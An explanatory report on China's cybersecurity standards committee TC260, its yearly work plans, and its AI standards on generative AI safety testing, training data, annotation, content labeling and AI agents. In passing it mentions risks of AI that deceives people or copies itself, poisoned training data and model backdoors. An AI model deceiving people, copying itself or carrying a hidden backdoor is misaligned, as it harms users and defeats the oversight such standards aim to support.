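# The yearly work plans of China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and their AI security priorities

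## What the work plan is and how an item in it becomes a standard

TC260 is the committee that drafts China's national standards for cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. Each spring it publishes a work plan (工作要点, "key points of work"), a short list of its tasks for the year. Every edition since 2023 has mentioned AI. TC260 writes its standards mainly to support government regulation, so a task in the plan can be an early sign of what AI companies will later have to do. But a task may never become a binding standard, because several other bodies have to act first.

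### The committee

Three bodies lead TC260, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that reports on Chinese standard-setting. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves standards projects in every field, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industries. The CAC has the most control over the committee because one of its deputy directors, Wang Jingtao, chairs it. Wang urged members in April 2025 to emphasize the "binding power of standards" in support of laws and policies, according to SESEC's *TC260 organized its first standards week of 2025 in Suzhou, Jiangsu Province*.

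The CAC also has a Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and some official notices about standards use only that name. The CAC issued opinions under that name in August 2016 calling for a unified and authoritative system of cybersecurity standards, according to China Justice Observer's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization (2016)*.

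The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state research institute, serves as TC260's secretariat. Working groups deal with the standards. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists groups for cryptography, authentication, security assessment, communications, security management, and data. It also lists a special group for emerging technologies, a study group for international standards, and WG9, which covers AI. TC260 set up WG9 in spring 2026. Until then, AI had belonged to the emerging-technologies group, which was new in 2024.

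The committee's name also changed. It was the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee in 2023 and has been the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee since 2024. Some English-language trackers still used the old name in 2026, so "TC260" is the safer search term.

### The plan and its reach

TC260 approved the 2024 work plan at its plenary, the meeting of the full committee, on 2 April 2024 and released it on 7 April, according to SESEC. The 2023 plan came out on 13 April 2023. SAC publishes its own key points for standardization in all fields earlier in the year. SESEC's *China Releases the Key Points for the National Standardization Work in 2024* reports that SAC published that year's key points, with 90 tasks, on 19 February.

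New standards are only part of a work plan. SESEC counts 15 tasks in the 2023 plan, seven of which concern standards in key fields. The rest cover training and promotion, international work and the committee's own procedures. Few standards appear by name. The most specific targets in the 2023 plan were for international work, such as winning approval for at least two new international projects.

The 2024 plan requires TC260's working groups and members to organize their work around the listed tasks. The plan places no obligations on companies outside the committee. TC260 also cannot turn a task into a national standard on its own. SAC has to approve each project, and only the State Council, China's cabinet, or a body it authorizes can publish a mandatory standard.

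### From a line in the plan to a standard in force

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), to which SAC belongs, sets out the official sequence in its general rules on national standards, the *国家标准管理办法* (2022). The steps are proposal, project approval, drafting, comment, technical review, numbering, approval and publication. TC260 has added some steps at the start.

The committee begins by working out which standards it needs. SESEC reports that the committee's working groups discussed the needs for 2026 in September 2025. On 30 January 2026 the committee announced a list of 48 proposed projects, each with a title, a document type and a responsible working group. Organizations that wanted to help draft the standards had until 4 March to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee announced First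 Batch of National Cybersecurity*. The list came out before the spring plan, so by April some of the plan's tasks may already have a title and candidates to draft them.

Proposals then go before the working groups at a "standards week", which TC260 has held twice a year since 2017. In June 2024 the groups discussed 46 proposals alongside more than 50 projects already under way, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 Cybersecurity Standard Week in 2024*. At this stage outsiders can follow a proposal only by its title, which may not appear in later lists. In December 2024 SESEC expected proposals on cross-border data transfers and on battery data to become formal projects. Neither title was among the open projects in April 2026, so TC260 may have finished, renamed or dropped them.

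A project becomes official when SAC gives it a plan number. SAC does this in batches. It gave numbers to 26 TC260 projects in March 2023, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Notice on Issuing the Plan of First Batch*, and to seven in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards* reports that after the February batch, the secretariat told the working groups to prepare an implementation plan for each project and to supervise the organization leading the drafting.

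A plan number shows the project's year, the type of standard and the department in charge. In 20263116-Q-252, the number for a planned mandatory standard on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools), the first four digits are the year, Q means mandatory (T would mean recommended), and 252 is the code for the CAC. The number comes from SAC's notice of 27 June 2026, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), issued about three months after WG9 discussed the draft. SAC allowed 18 months for the work, the longest period for any of the 29 projects in the batch, which suggests completion around the end of 2027.

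A project then goes through drafting, public comment, expert review and approval. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists 84 open projects, of which 28 were in drafting, 13 were out for public comment, 7 were under review and 36 were awaiting approval. Projects with the same deadline can progress at different speeds. In July 2025 SAC gave nine revisions of existing standards 16 months each, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for recommended national standards*. Of what appear to be the same nine projects, which have consecutive plan numbers, three were awaiting approval in April 2026, one was under review, four were out for comment and one was still in drafting. Some projects remain open for years. A standard on supply chains for critical infrastructure has a plan number from 2019 and was still under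 review in April 2026. Another, on how smartphones manage apps' use of personal information, dates from 2022 and was still awaiting approval.

Drafts also change before approval. Foreign companies objected to a draft on office devices because of its "political factors" and because it made compliance with a voluntary standard compulsory. SESEC reports that both had been removed by June 2024, when the draft was awaiting approval. A new regulation can also force a rewrite. TC260 planned a mandatory standard on human-like AI services in parallel with a CAC regulation on the same subject. The CAC issued the final regulation in April 2026, so the drafters now have to revise their text to fit it. WG9's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027.

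A standard receives its permanent number and effective date when it is published. It usually takes effect some months later, which gives companies time to adapt.

Anyone can follow a numbered project in SAMR's public standards database. The plan number is a better search key than an English title, but SESEC's documents conflict on at least one number. SESEC's project list has an industrial firewall standard under 20260700, while SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) has the revised personal information security specification under the same number. Status labels can also differ. At about the same time, a standard on grading the security of AI applications was "under drafting" in the project list and a "draft for comment" on the WG9 agenda. A text may therefore circulate inside a working group before the public can see it.

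### What each type of document can require

| Document | Code | Who approves or issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | GB | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Companies must meet all its technical requirements |
| Recommended standard | GB/T | SAC | Voluntary, unless a law or regulator relies on it |
| Guidance technical document | GB/Z | SAC | Guidance |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | TC260's own | TC260 | None of its own, but regulators may rely on it |

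The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. A GB/Z document is a national document that has gone through SAC, whereas TC260 issues its own technical documents and practice guides directly, which can be much faster.

Mandatory standards are for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. SAMR's rules for them, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), require each one to have a department to enforce it and a legal basis for dealing with violations. They are rare in this field. Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, searched the national database for "cybersecurity" and "information security" and found 568 national standards. Five were mandatory, including GB 45438-2025, on labeling AI-generated content. The search terms probably missed a few. GB 46864-2025, on wiping data from electronic products, is also mandatory, but its title uses the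 term "data security" instead.

A recommended standard can gain legal force when a law or regulation cites it, because obeying the law then means following the standard, Xi and Liu explain. Recommended standards can hardly gain force this way under the Cybersecurity Law, because the three articles that cite standards refer to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards, which Xi and Liu take to mean only mandatory standards. Ministries have cited standards more freely in their own rules. The 2007 measures on protecting information systems by security level cite 16 standards directly, including recommended ones on operating systems and databases.

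A regulator can get much the same effect by testing or certifying products against a text, and the text's formal rank then matters little. In November 2025 the CAC proposed security labels for internet-connected products, beginning with household cameras. SESEC reports that TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the testing basis for the scheme, and that a working group at the following standards week took up a proposal to build a national standard on it. Although the guide isn't binding on its own, a manufacturer that wants the label will have to satisfy it.

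TC260's data group sorts data security standards into basic, advanced and excellent levels. The basic level contains the standards that directly support companies' legal obligations.

### Safety, security and 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to pick one. In writing about AI, that choice can suggest a distinction that is not in the Chinese. English readers may take "AI security" to mean protecting a system from hackers, and "AI safety" to mean preventing the system from doing harm.

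In 2026, SESEC published nearly the same text under two headlines: "AI Safety Takes Center Stage" in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) and "AI Security Takes Center Stage" on its website. SAC's official English title for the AI agent project uses "security", but the draft covers emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations, which many English speakers would call safety issues. "AI safety standards" is the better general translation, with "security" kept for official English titles that use it.

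### How to read a plan

The verb in a work plan item suggests how close the item is to becoming a standard. "Research" usually means a study, a report or at most a proposal. "Accelerate" means drafting that is under way or should begin soon, and "publish" means a text close to completion. A speech that Wang Jingtao gave at the December 2024 standards week, summarized by SESEC, allows a small check of this reading. Wang called for the release of the mandatory labeling standard, and it came out in 2025. He asked for more research on autonomous driving, and in spring 2026 a standard for driverless vehicle services was still a new proposal. "Accelerate" was a poorer guide, because Wang used it both for audits of personal information protection, where a standard appeared in 2025, and for graded data protection, where the draft was still out for public comment in April 2026.

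If a line in the plan gives a standard's title or, better, its plan number, a reader can look up the project's stage and judge how much work remains. A line that names only a field doesn't commit TC260 to any particular standard. The 2023 plan mentioned generative AI this way, without detailed actions.

Finally, an item is more likely to become a standard if a regulation needs it. The audit standard had such a regulation, a set of administrative measures on those audits, while the slower data protection standard supports the Data Security Law in general and was already in trouble over its breadth in 2024. Even when a regulation needs a standard, the standard may still be slow to appear. The 2007 measures on information systems cited three standards that did not yet exist. Xi and Liu found that these came out in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

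## What each edition says about AI

SESEC summarized the 2023 and 2024 work plans in English, so the verbs quoted below are translations, and the original Chinese verbs may be weaker or stronger. No text or summary of the 2025 plan is readily available, and it is unclear whether TC260 published a plan for 2026. AI features heavily in the committee's other documents from 2025 and 2026, but those documents don't show what any work plan for those years contained.

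The best substitute for the missing plans is TC260's annual list of needed standards, such as the 48 proposed projects it announced in January 2026. These lists name individual projects, while the plans mostly name fields. The table covers the plans for the first two years and the first batch of needed standards for the other two.

| Topic | 2023 plan | 2024 plan | 2025 needs list | 2026 needs list |
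|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, or AI in general | Mentioned | Mentioned | Tied to named standards | Tied to named standards |
| A standards system for AI | Absent | Mentioned | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Labeling of AI-generated content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Training data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Minors' use of AI | Absent | Absent | Tied to a named standard | Absent |
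| AI agents | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tied to a named standard |
| International AI standards | Mentioned | Mentioned | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

"Absent" means that the English summaries don't mention the topic. The summaries are selective, so the Chinese documents may still include it.

### 2023: one new technology among several

The 2023 plan, released on 13 April, has four parts, and the first is about standards in key fields. Generative AI appears near the end of that part, in two tasks about new technologies whose use creates risks. The same tasks cover blockchain consensus mechanisms, drones, quantum cryptography, 6G, zero trust (an approach to network security that trusts no user or device by default) and privacy computing (analyzing data without exposing it).

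The tasks listed before these are more concrete and cover critical infrastructure, the software supply chain, large internet platforms, the data system and specialized security products. SESEC found specific actions for each of these fields, such as carrying out a study or drafting a standard, but for generative AI it found only a general statement that standards were needed. Some of the work had already begun. Six days after the plan came out, the Ministry of Public Security hosted a conference of more than 300 people to promote a standard on critical infrastructure.

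AI is also missing from SESEC's account of the plan's first task, which was to work out what standards China needed and improve the standards system. The main subjects were data security, personal information, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The two national standards SESEC identifies by plan number concern open-source software and IPv6 internet addresses.

A company reading the plan in April 2023 could therefore tell that TC260 saw generative AI as a source of risk, but not which standards would follow or when. SESEC connects the plan to cybersecurity legislation, a national outline for developing standards and China's data policy, but does not mention any AI regulation.

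### 2024: a standards system and urgent standards

The 2024 plan, which came out on 7 April, has five parts. AI appears in three of them: planning and research, the drafting of standards, and international work. The other two cover promotion and the committee's working methods.

The planning task is to "optimize" the standards systems for critical areas. SESEC gives critical infrastructure, data and generative AI as examples. Infrastructure and data were already established fields in the 2023 plan, so generative AI was now listed alongside more established fields. A standards system is only a map of existing and planned standards, so this kind of item can lead to a long list of titles without committing TC260 to finish any of them.

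The drafting item is stronger. TC260 was to accelerate the "research and formulation" of urgently needed standards, including standards on the security of generative AI. The list also included data security, data trading services, minors' personal information, the classification of important data, and technical requirements to support security certification and inspection. But "research and formulation" could still cover anything from a first study to a finished draft, and SESEC's summary contains no title or deadline for an AI standard.

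Of the technologies listed with generative AI in 2023, only quantum technology reappears in SESEC's 2024 summary, under international work. The others may still have been in the plan, since SESEC listed only key takeaways. The plan also called for reports and white papers on emerging technologies and future risks. These would be the expected place for fields that TC260 was still only watching, which no longer included generative AI.

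The planning item seems to have produced a result within ten months. TC260 opened a draft AI safety standards system for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. The draft covered AI in general and mapped 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy and research. However, SESEC traces the draft to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal from October 2023, and to a governance framework that TC260 released in September 2024. The initiative is older than the 2024 plan, so TC260 may simply have used the plan to pass on a priority set higher up.

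### 2025: three named AI projects

Without the text of the 2025 plan, it is impossible to know what it contained on content labeling, training data or the standards system. Labeling was a priority going into the year, since TC260's chair had called in December 2024 for the release of the labeling standard. The draft standards system was out for comment only weeks before a spring plan would have been due. Neither fact shows how the plan handled the subject or whether it set a date.

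The needs list is more informative. The regulatory news service MLex reported on the first batch for 2025 on 2 April of that year. As MLex's *Personal-data security, AI security standards on China's TC260 2025 agenda* (2025) sets out, TC260 planned three AI standards:

- assessment of AI security capabilities
- classification and grading of the security of AI applications
- security of AI applications for minors

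In 2024 the urgent field was the "security of generative AI". None of the three 2025 titles, at least in MLex's English, is limited to generative AI, so TC260 was by then drafting standards for AI applications of all kinds. The 2024 plan listed minors' personal information and generative AI as separate fields, while the 2025 list contains a project that combines minors and AI.

Data is a larger subject on the list than AI. Most of the non-AI projects in MLex's summary concern data, particularly personal data. They include a revision of the standards on personal information security, guidelines for small companies that handle personal data, and rules for crawling data from the web. Others cover outsourced data processing and data that vehicles collect.

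Labeling and training data do not appear in MLex's summary. A needs list is for new projects, and the labeling standard was almost finished by then, so the omission doesn't mean TC260 had lost interest in these topics. A topic can drop off the list because a standard on it is already being developed.

All three AI projects were still active a year later and were on WG9's agenda in spring 2026 as drafts for comment, according to SESEC. That is a good record for a list of proposals, though three projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. A company that read the list in April 2025 had at least a year before any of the three would be final.

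TC260 then turned to the needs for 2026, the first year of a new five-year plan. SESEC reports that the chair, Wang Jingtao, told the April 2025 standards week that 2025 was the last year of China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the year for planning the 15th. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* reports that the working groups discussed the 2026 needs in September at the Kunming standards week, which also included a panel on AI security.

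### 2026: AI agents, and a gap in the list

Early April would have been the usual time for TC260 to publish a 2026 work plan. The standards week of 31 March to 3 April included a plenary session, where four of the eight speeches were about AI. SESEC attended the week and reported on the speeches, the new working groups and several of the proposed standards, but did not mention a work plan. TC260 may have adopted one separately or later in the year.

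Digital Policy Alert sorts the 48 projects on the January needs list into 17 fields, two of which are explicitly about AI: "artificial intelligence and large model security" and "intelligent agents". Agents were a new topic, absent from the summaries of the 2023 and 2024 plans and of the 2025 list.

Searching the fields for "AI" would probably miss some of the AI work. At the spring standards week, TC260's data group took up a proposal on protecting the personal information of people who use AI systems. A list sorted by field could easily put this under "personal information protection", yet it would affect how AI companies build their products. SESEC reports that the proposal would have companies let users opt out, within four clicks, of having their data used for training. Companies would also have to stop data that a user has deleted from appearing in a model's outputs.

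"Cybersecurity labelling", one of the 17 fields, presumably refers to the planned security labels for cameras and other connected products, not to labels on AI-generated content.

TC260's AI work appears to have grown quickly. WG9 discussed eight new proposals for 2026 at its first meeting, and the data group had two more on AI, which makes at least ten in one week. MLex's summary of the 2025 list had three. The counts are not strictly comparable, because MLex may have left out some projects and some of the ten may not come from the January list, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real increase. TC260 began recruiting members for WG9 on 20 March, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026).

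According to Digital Policy Alert, every project on the January list is either a recommended standard or a guidance document, so the list has a serious gap for anyone trying to predict binding rules. The two AI standards with the most legal force, on human-like AI services and on AI agents, cannot have been on it in their mandatory form. WG9 considered both about two months later.

The CAC itself proposed the standard on agents. SESEC reports that the CAC had also published its draft regulation on human-like services in December 2025, a month before the needs list appeared. In this case, the regulator's draft was an earlier and better warning than anything in TC260's annual documents.

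### The plans' international goals for AI

The plans also set goals for TC260's work in international standards bodies, where AI became a higher priority too. In 2023, the committee wanted to concentrate its international work on areas including AI and digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects or systems). But its numerical targets were for other subjects. TC260 wanted approval for new projects, including one on the security of civilian drones. It also wanted to move at least two existing proposals, on industrial internet platforms and connected home devices, to their next stage.

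A year later TC260 aimed to "ensure the approval" of international proposals on AI and quantum technology. This is a firmer goal than a general focus on AI, but SESEC does not give the proposals' titles or number, so it is hard to say whether TC260 succeeded.

"Approval" can also mean different things here. By May 2023, SESEC considered the targets in that year's plan mostly met. The drone proposal had passed a ballot, but only as a preliminary work item, a stage before a formal project. A second proposal, on computing jointly with data that each party keeps secret, was still waiting for its vote. If TC260 counted AI proposals the same way, it could have met the 2024 goal long before an international standard was available.

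The partners that SESEC singles out changed from the Belt and Road countries, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the BRICS group of emerging economies for 2023 to the United States, the European Union and Japan for 2024. TC260 also planned to apply to host the 2025 meeting of SC 27, the international subcommittee for information security standards. SESEC reports that the chair of SC 27, Andreas Wolf, spoke at the Kunming standards week that September.

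A TC260 study group, new in spring 2026, is responsible for tracking international standards, comparing them with Chinese ones and supporting Chinese proposals abroad. WG9 discussed two projects to translate standards into foreign languages. Foreign rules also influence the Chinese drafts. SESEC describes the proposal on AI users' personal information as aligned with the EU's data protection law and AI Act, and with the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST.

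## Checking the generative AI, training data and labeling items against results

Four national standards on generative AI took effect in the autumn of 2025. Three, on basic safety requirements, training data and data annotation, are recommended standards that support a 2023 regulation. The fourth, on labeling AI-generated content, is mandatory and supports a 2025 regulation. None of the four appears in the English summaries of the 2023 and 2024 work plans.

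The 2023 regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other government bodies issued it on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The regulation is fairly abstract. For example, one clause quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls for "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. ChinaTalk considers registration the most important way of enforcing the regulation, because companies must document their compliance when they register. Article 17 also calls for a security assessment, and SESEC describes TC260's basic requirements as the standard for that assessment.

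### From draft to effect

TC260 first released a draft technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 11 October 2023 and the final version on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed on 17 May 2024.

| | Basic requirements | Training data | Annotation | Labeling |
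|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | GB/T 45654-2025 | GB/T 45652-2025 | GB/T 45674-2025 | GB 45438-2025 |
| Regulation it serves | 2023 interim measures | 2023 interim measures, through the basic requirements | 2023 interim measures, through the basic requirements | 2025 labeling measures |
| Earlier TC260 text | Technical document: draft 11 Oct 2023, final 29 Feb 2024 (4.6) | Part of the same technical document | Part of the same technical document | Practice guide, 2023 |
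| Draft standard | 17 May 2024 (2.6) | 3 Apr 2024 (1.1) | 3 Apr 2024 (1.1) | 14 Sep 2024 |
| Publication | 25 Apr 2025 (11.3) | 25 Apr 2025 (12.7) | 25 Apr 2025 (12.7) | 28 Feb 2025 (5.5) |
| In force | 1 Nov 2025 (6.2) | 1 Nov 2025 (6.2) | 1 Nov 2025 (6.2) | 1 Sep 2025 (6.1) |
| Months from draft standard to effect | 17.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 11.6 |

Public comment took up little of this time. According to Digital Policy Alert, the training data draft was open for comment from 3 April to 2 June 2024, and the labeling draft from 14 September to 13 November (*Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method*). After comments closed, the training data standard took almost 11 more months and the labeling standard took three and a half.

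Officially, companies had about six months between the standards' publication and the date they took effect, but TC260 posted the text of the basic requirements on its website only on 30 June 2025, which left four months for anyone who did not already have it. Some companies knew the contents much earlier. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafters, and SESEC reports that TC260's secretariat held a session on 28 April 2024 to recruit companies for trials of the three recommended standards.

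### What the basic requirements make a company do

SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. It requires companies to filter their training data, test their models, take complaints and employ people to monitor the output. Companies must also let users opt out, within four clicks, of having their input used for training. TC260's data group took up this rule again in 2026.

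The tests use a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful content, which matter for sensitive services such as medical information

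The company writes its own test questions. The main bank must have at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose how to spread the remaining 870. It also needs two smaller banks, one with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and one with at least 500 that it should answer. The standard recommends monthly updates.

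A hypothetical company trains a text chatbot on 50 million documents. Staff read 4,000 of them, chosen at random, and find one of the listed risks in 120, so the pass rate is 97%, above the required 96%. The company then runs keyword filters and classifiers over 10% of the data, or 5 million documents. These flag 75,000, so the pass rate is 98.5%, above the required 98%. If the company had also trained on images, it would have to repeat both checks on them.

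The model comes next:

| Test | Questions drawn | Required result | First attempt | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 safe | 930 | 960 |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 safe | 915 | 955 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 279 | 291 |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refused | 6 | 18 |

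On the first attempt, the model refuses too few dangerous questions. The company retrains it to be more cautious, but then it refuses too many ordinary ones. The company has to adjust it again because all four results must be good enough at the same time. The questions the model should answer have to include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid every sensitive subject.

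These scores are hard to compare between companies because the standard controls the number of questions and the risks they cover, but not their difficulty. A company with easy questions will score higher than one with hard ones, even if their models are equally safe. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the standard, also doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

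Under the earlier technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), failing a test didn't necessarily end an application. When a company filed its service with the regulator, it had to submit an assessment report that gave a separate result for every clause. If it didn't meet a clause, it had to explain why and describe how it planned to fix the problem. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report. The national standard contains the tests but not these reporting rules.

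### What the training data and annotation standards add

SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers the general data a model first learns from and the specialized data developers use to adapt it. A company has to check each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source. The company must record where the data came from, down to the web address, and can't collect data from websites whose owners refuse. If it uses foreign data, it has to mix in a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data, but the standard doesn't specify a figure.

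Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as images or text in one language. Taken literally, this rule allows at most 100 sources per type, but a collection of web pages can easily draw on thousands of sites. A company could perhaps count a whole dataset as one source. The evaluation method suggests this reading, since it applies the 1% figure under the heading of open-source datasets.

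Annotation means writing, labeling or rating examples from which a model learns. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. In one of its safety examples, a user asks for help downloading pirated software. The good response refuses, explains that this is illegal and suggests free legal alternatives, while the bad one offers download links.

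Annotators must take safety training and pass an exam before they start. A reviewer must approve every safety example, and the company must discard a whole batch if more than 5% of its safety examples fail. Functional examples need only spot checks, but the company must discard the batch if one of them contains illegal content.

### Visible labels, hidden labels and provider codes

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies published the labeling regulation, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 14 March 2025. The measures assign duties to AI companies, platforms, app stores and users. The technical details are in SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

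An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. On text, images and video, it normally has to contain "AI" or the Chinese equivalent, and a word for "generated" or "synthesized". Text can carry a small "AI" mark instead. The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. A video must show lettering of the same size in its opening frames for at least two seconds. Audio can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

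SESEC reports that explicit labels are compulsory only where the public is likely to be confused. The standard's examples include chatbots, cloned voices and swapped faces. A user can ask for content without an explicit label, and the AI company may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling. The company must then keep records for at least six months. This exception was already in the draft.

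An implicit label is part of a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It has a field marked "AIGC" with the name or code of the company that generated the file and a unique number for the content. When someone uploads the file, the platform has to look for this field, show a notice next to the content and add its own name or code and number. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that the content came from AI, the platform has to state that it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it has to mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The metadata has a separate value for each case: labeled, declared by the user or detected by the platform.

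This system depends on the metadata surviving, and a screenshot, for example, would lose it. A watermark embedded in the image or sound could be more durable, but the standard leaves watermarks optional. The measures do forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or providing tools for doing so.

Codes identify companies more reliably than names, which can vary or change. TC260 wrote a practice guide with coding rules for AI companies and platforms. It took comments from 23 January to 5 February 2025 and adopted the guide on 14 March, the day the CAC published the measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. The process took 50 days, compared with five and a half months from draft to publication for the labeling standard.

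### Why only labeling became mandatory

The CAC designed the labeling measures to work with a mandatory standard. Article 11 requires companies to follow mandatory national standards when they label content. The September 2024 draft already had such a rule, according to CGTN's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). The law firm CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* reports that the CAC released the draft standard on the same day as the draft measures. The CAC also proposed this standard, under its party name, while TC260 proposed the other three.

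How the labels work also suggests a practical reason for making the labeling standard mandatory. A platform can read another company's hidden label only if both use the same format, so a voluntary format would leave gaps wherever a company chose not to use it. Tests of a company's own model don't have this problem. The CAC can also look at the test results when a company files its service, which gives the recommended standards some force.

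The labeling measures also supply the enforcement that a mandatory standard needs, by giving the job to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities.

### What changed after the drafts

The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, objected that the annotation rules were unclear and inconsistent. The final texts are more consistent in at least one way, because those on annotation and training data both refer to the list of risks in the basic requirements, while the drafts each had their own list. Some rules became looser between the drafts and the final texts and others became stricter, but it is hard to tell which changes were responses to comments.

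The final data annotation standard is less demanding than the draft. SAMR's draft *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024) recommended that safety examples make up at least 30% of annotation for fine-tuning, while the final standard recommends 3% of all annotation. For 100,000 examples, this lowers the number of safety examples from 30,000 to 3,000, but the final standard also newly recommends 200 examples per risk, or 6,200 for a company that covers all 31 risks. The final standard drops the draft's preference for Chinese-made annotation platforms. The draft also prohibited anyone from holding more than one role in the same task, while the final standard only prohibits annotators from reviewing their own task.

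The training data rules became stricter after the draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). The final version added a 5% limit on illegal content and a 1% minimum per source to the collection rules. It also added checks for poisoned data, which attackers plant to make a model fail, and for false information in AI-generated training data. The 5% limit was already in TC260's technical document, so it wasn't new to companies.

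The national standard made mostly minor changes to the basic requirements. The technical document had required companies that built on someone else's model to use one already filed with the regulator, and to assess whether their supply of chips was secure. The national standard drops both rules, along with a passage on long-term risks such as AI that deceives people or copies itself. The technical document also called for action such as suspending users after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day, while the national standard lets companies set and announce their own limits. The national standard adds rules on backdoors in models and on AI that runs on users' own devices.

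### How well the plans predicted the standards

The 2023 plan correctly identified the field TC260 would work in, but it was not a useful guide to timing. TC260 published its draft technical document six months after the plan and the final version after ten and a half months. The national standard took two years and came into force more than 30 months after the plan.

The 2024 plan gave companies little new information, although it called for faster work on generative AI standards and all three recommended standards came out within 13 months. TC260 released the plan on 7 April, four days after the drafts on training data and annotation, which already covered those two standards in much more detail. The plan came 40 days before the draft national standard on basic requirements, but the main contents of that draft had been public since the previous October.

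Labeling was the plans' clearest failure as a guide to upcoming standards. The English summaries of the two plans don't mention it, yet a draft labeling standard came out five months after the 2024 plan, and the final version took effect before the other three standards. The plan's general phrase about generative AI security might have been meant to include labeling, but a company could not have learned from it that a mandatory standard was coming.

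A mention in a plan was therefore a fairly good sign that TC260 would produce something on the subject, but a poor guide to when it would appear or how binding it would be. Even this may overstate the plans' reliability, because the check started from four finished standards and so left out any AI work that TC260 planned and then dropped. Regulations were a better guide. TC260 released its first draft of the basic requirements three months after the interim measures, and the labeling standard came out at the same time as its own regulation.

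The early drafts were the best guide to the content of the rules. Geopolitechs reports that the October 2023 draft already had the 31 risks and the 5% limit that are in the national standard. The national standard also kept the question banks and pass rates from the final technical document, so a company that prepared for those tests in early 2024 had most of what it needed more than a year before the standard came out.

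## From single standards to a system covering frontier risks and AI agents

The standards on generative AI and labeling each cover one part of the field. In January 2025 TC260 released a draft plan of standards for the whole field, the AI Safety Standards System V1.0. It covered frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable AI, such as loss of human control or misuse for cyberattacks. TC260 doesn't seem to have finalized the plan, and several of the planned standards have not appeared. The exception is AI agents, which went in 17 months from one item among many to the subject of an approved project for a mandatory standard.

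### What the draft system contains

TC260 wrote the draft to support its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalog of AI risks and countermeasures from September 2024. An annex matches the draft to seven kinds of risk in the framework, according to SESEC (2025). Three come from the technology itself, namely its models and algorithms, data, and systems. The other four come from using AI and concern networks, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics.

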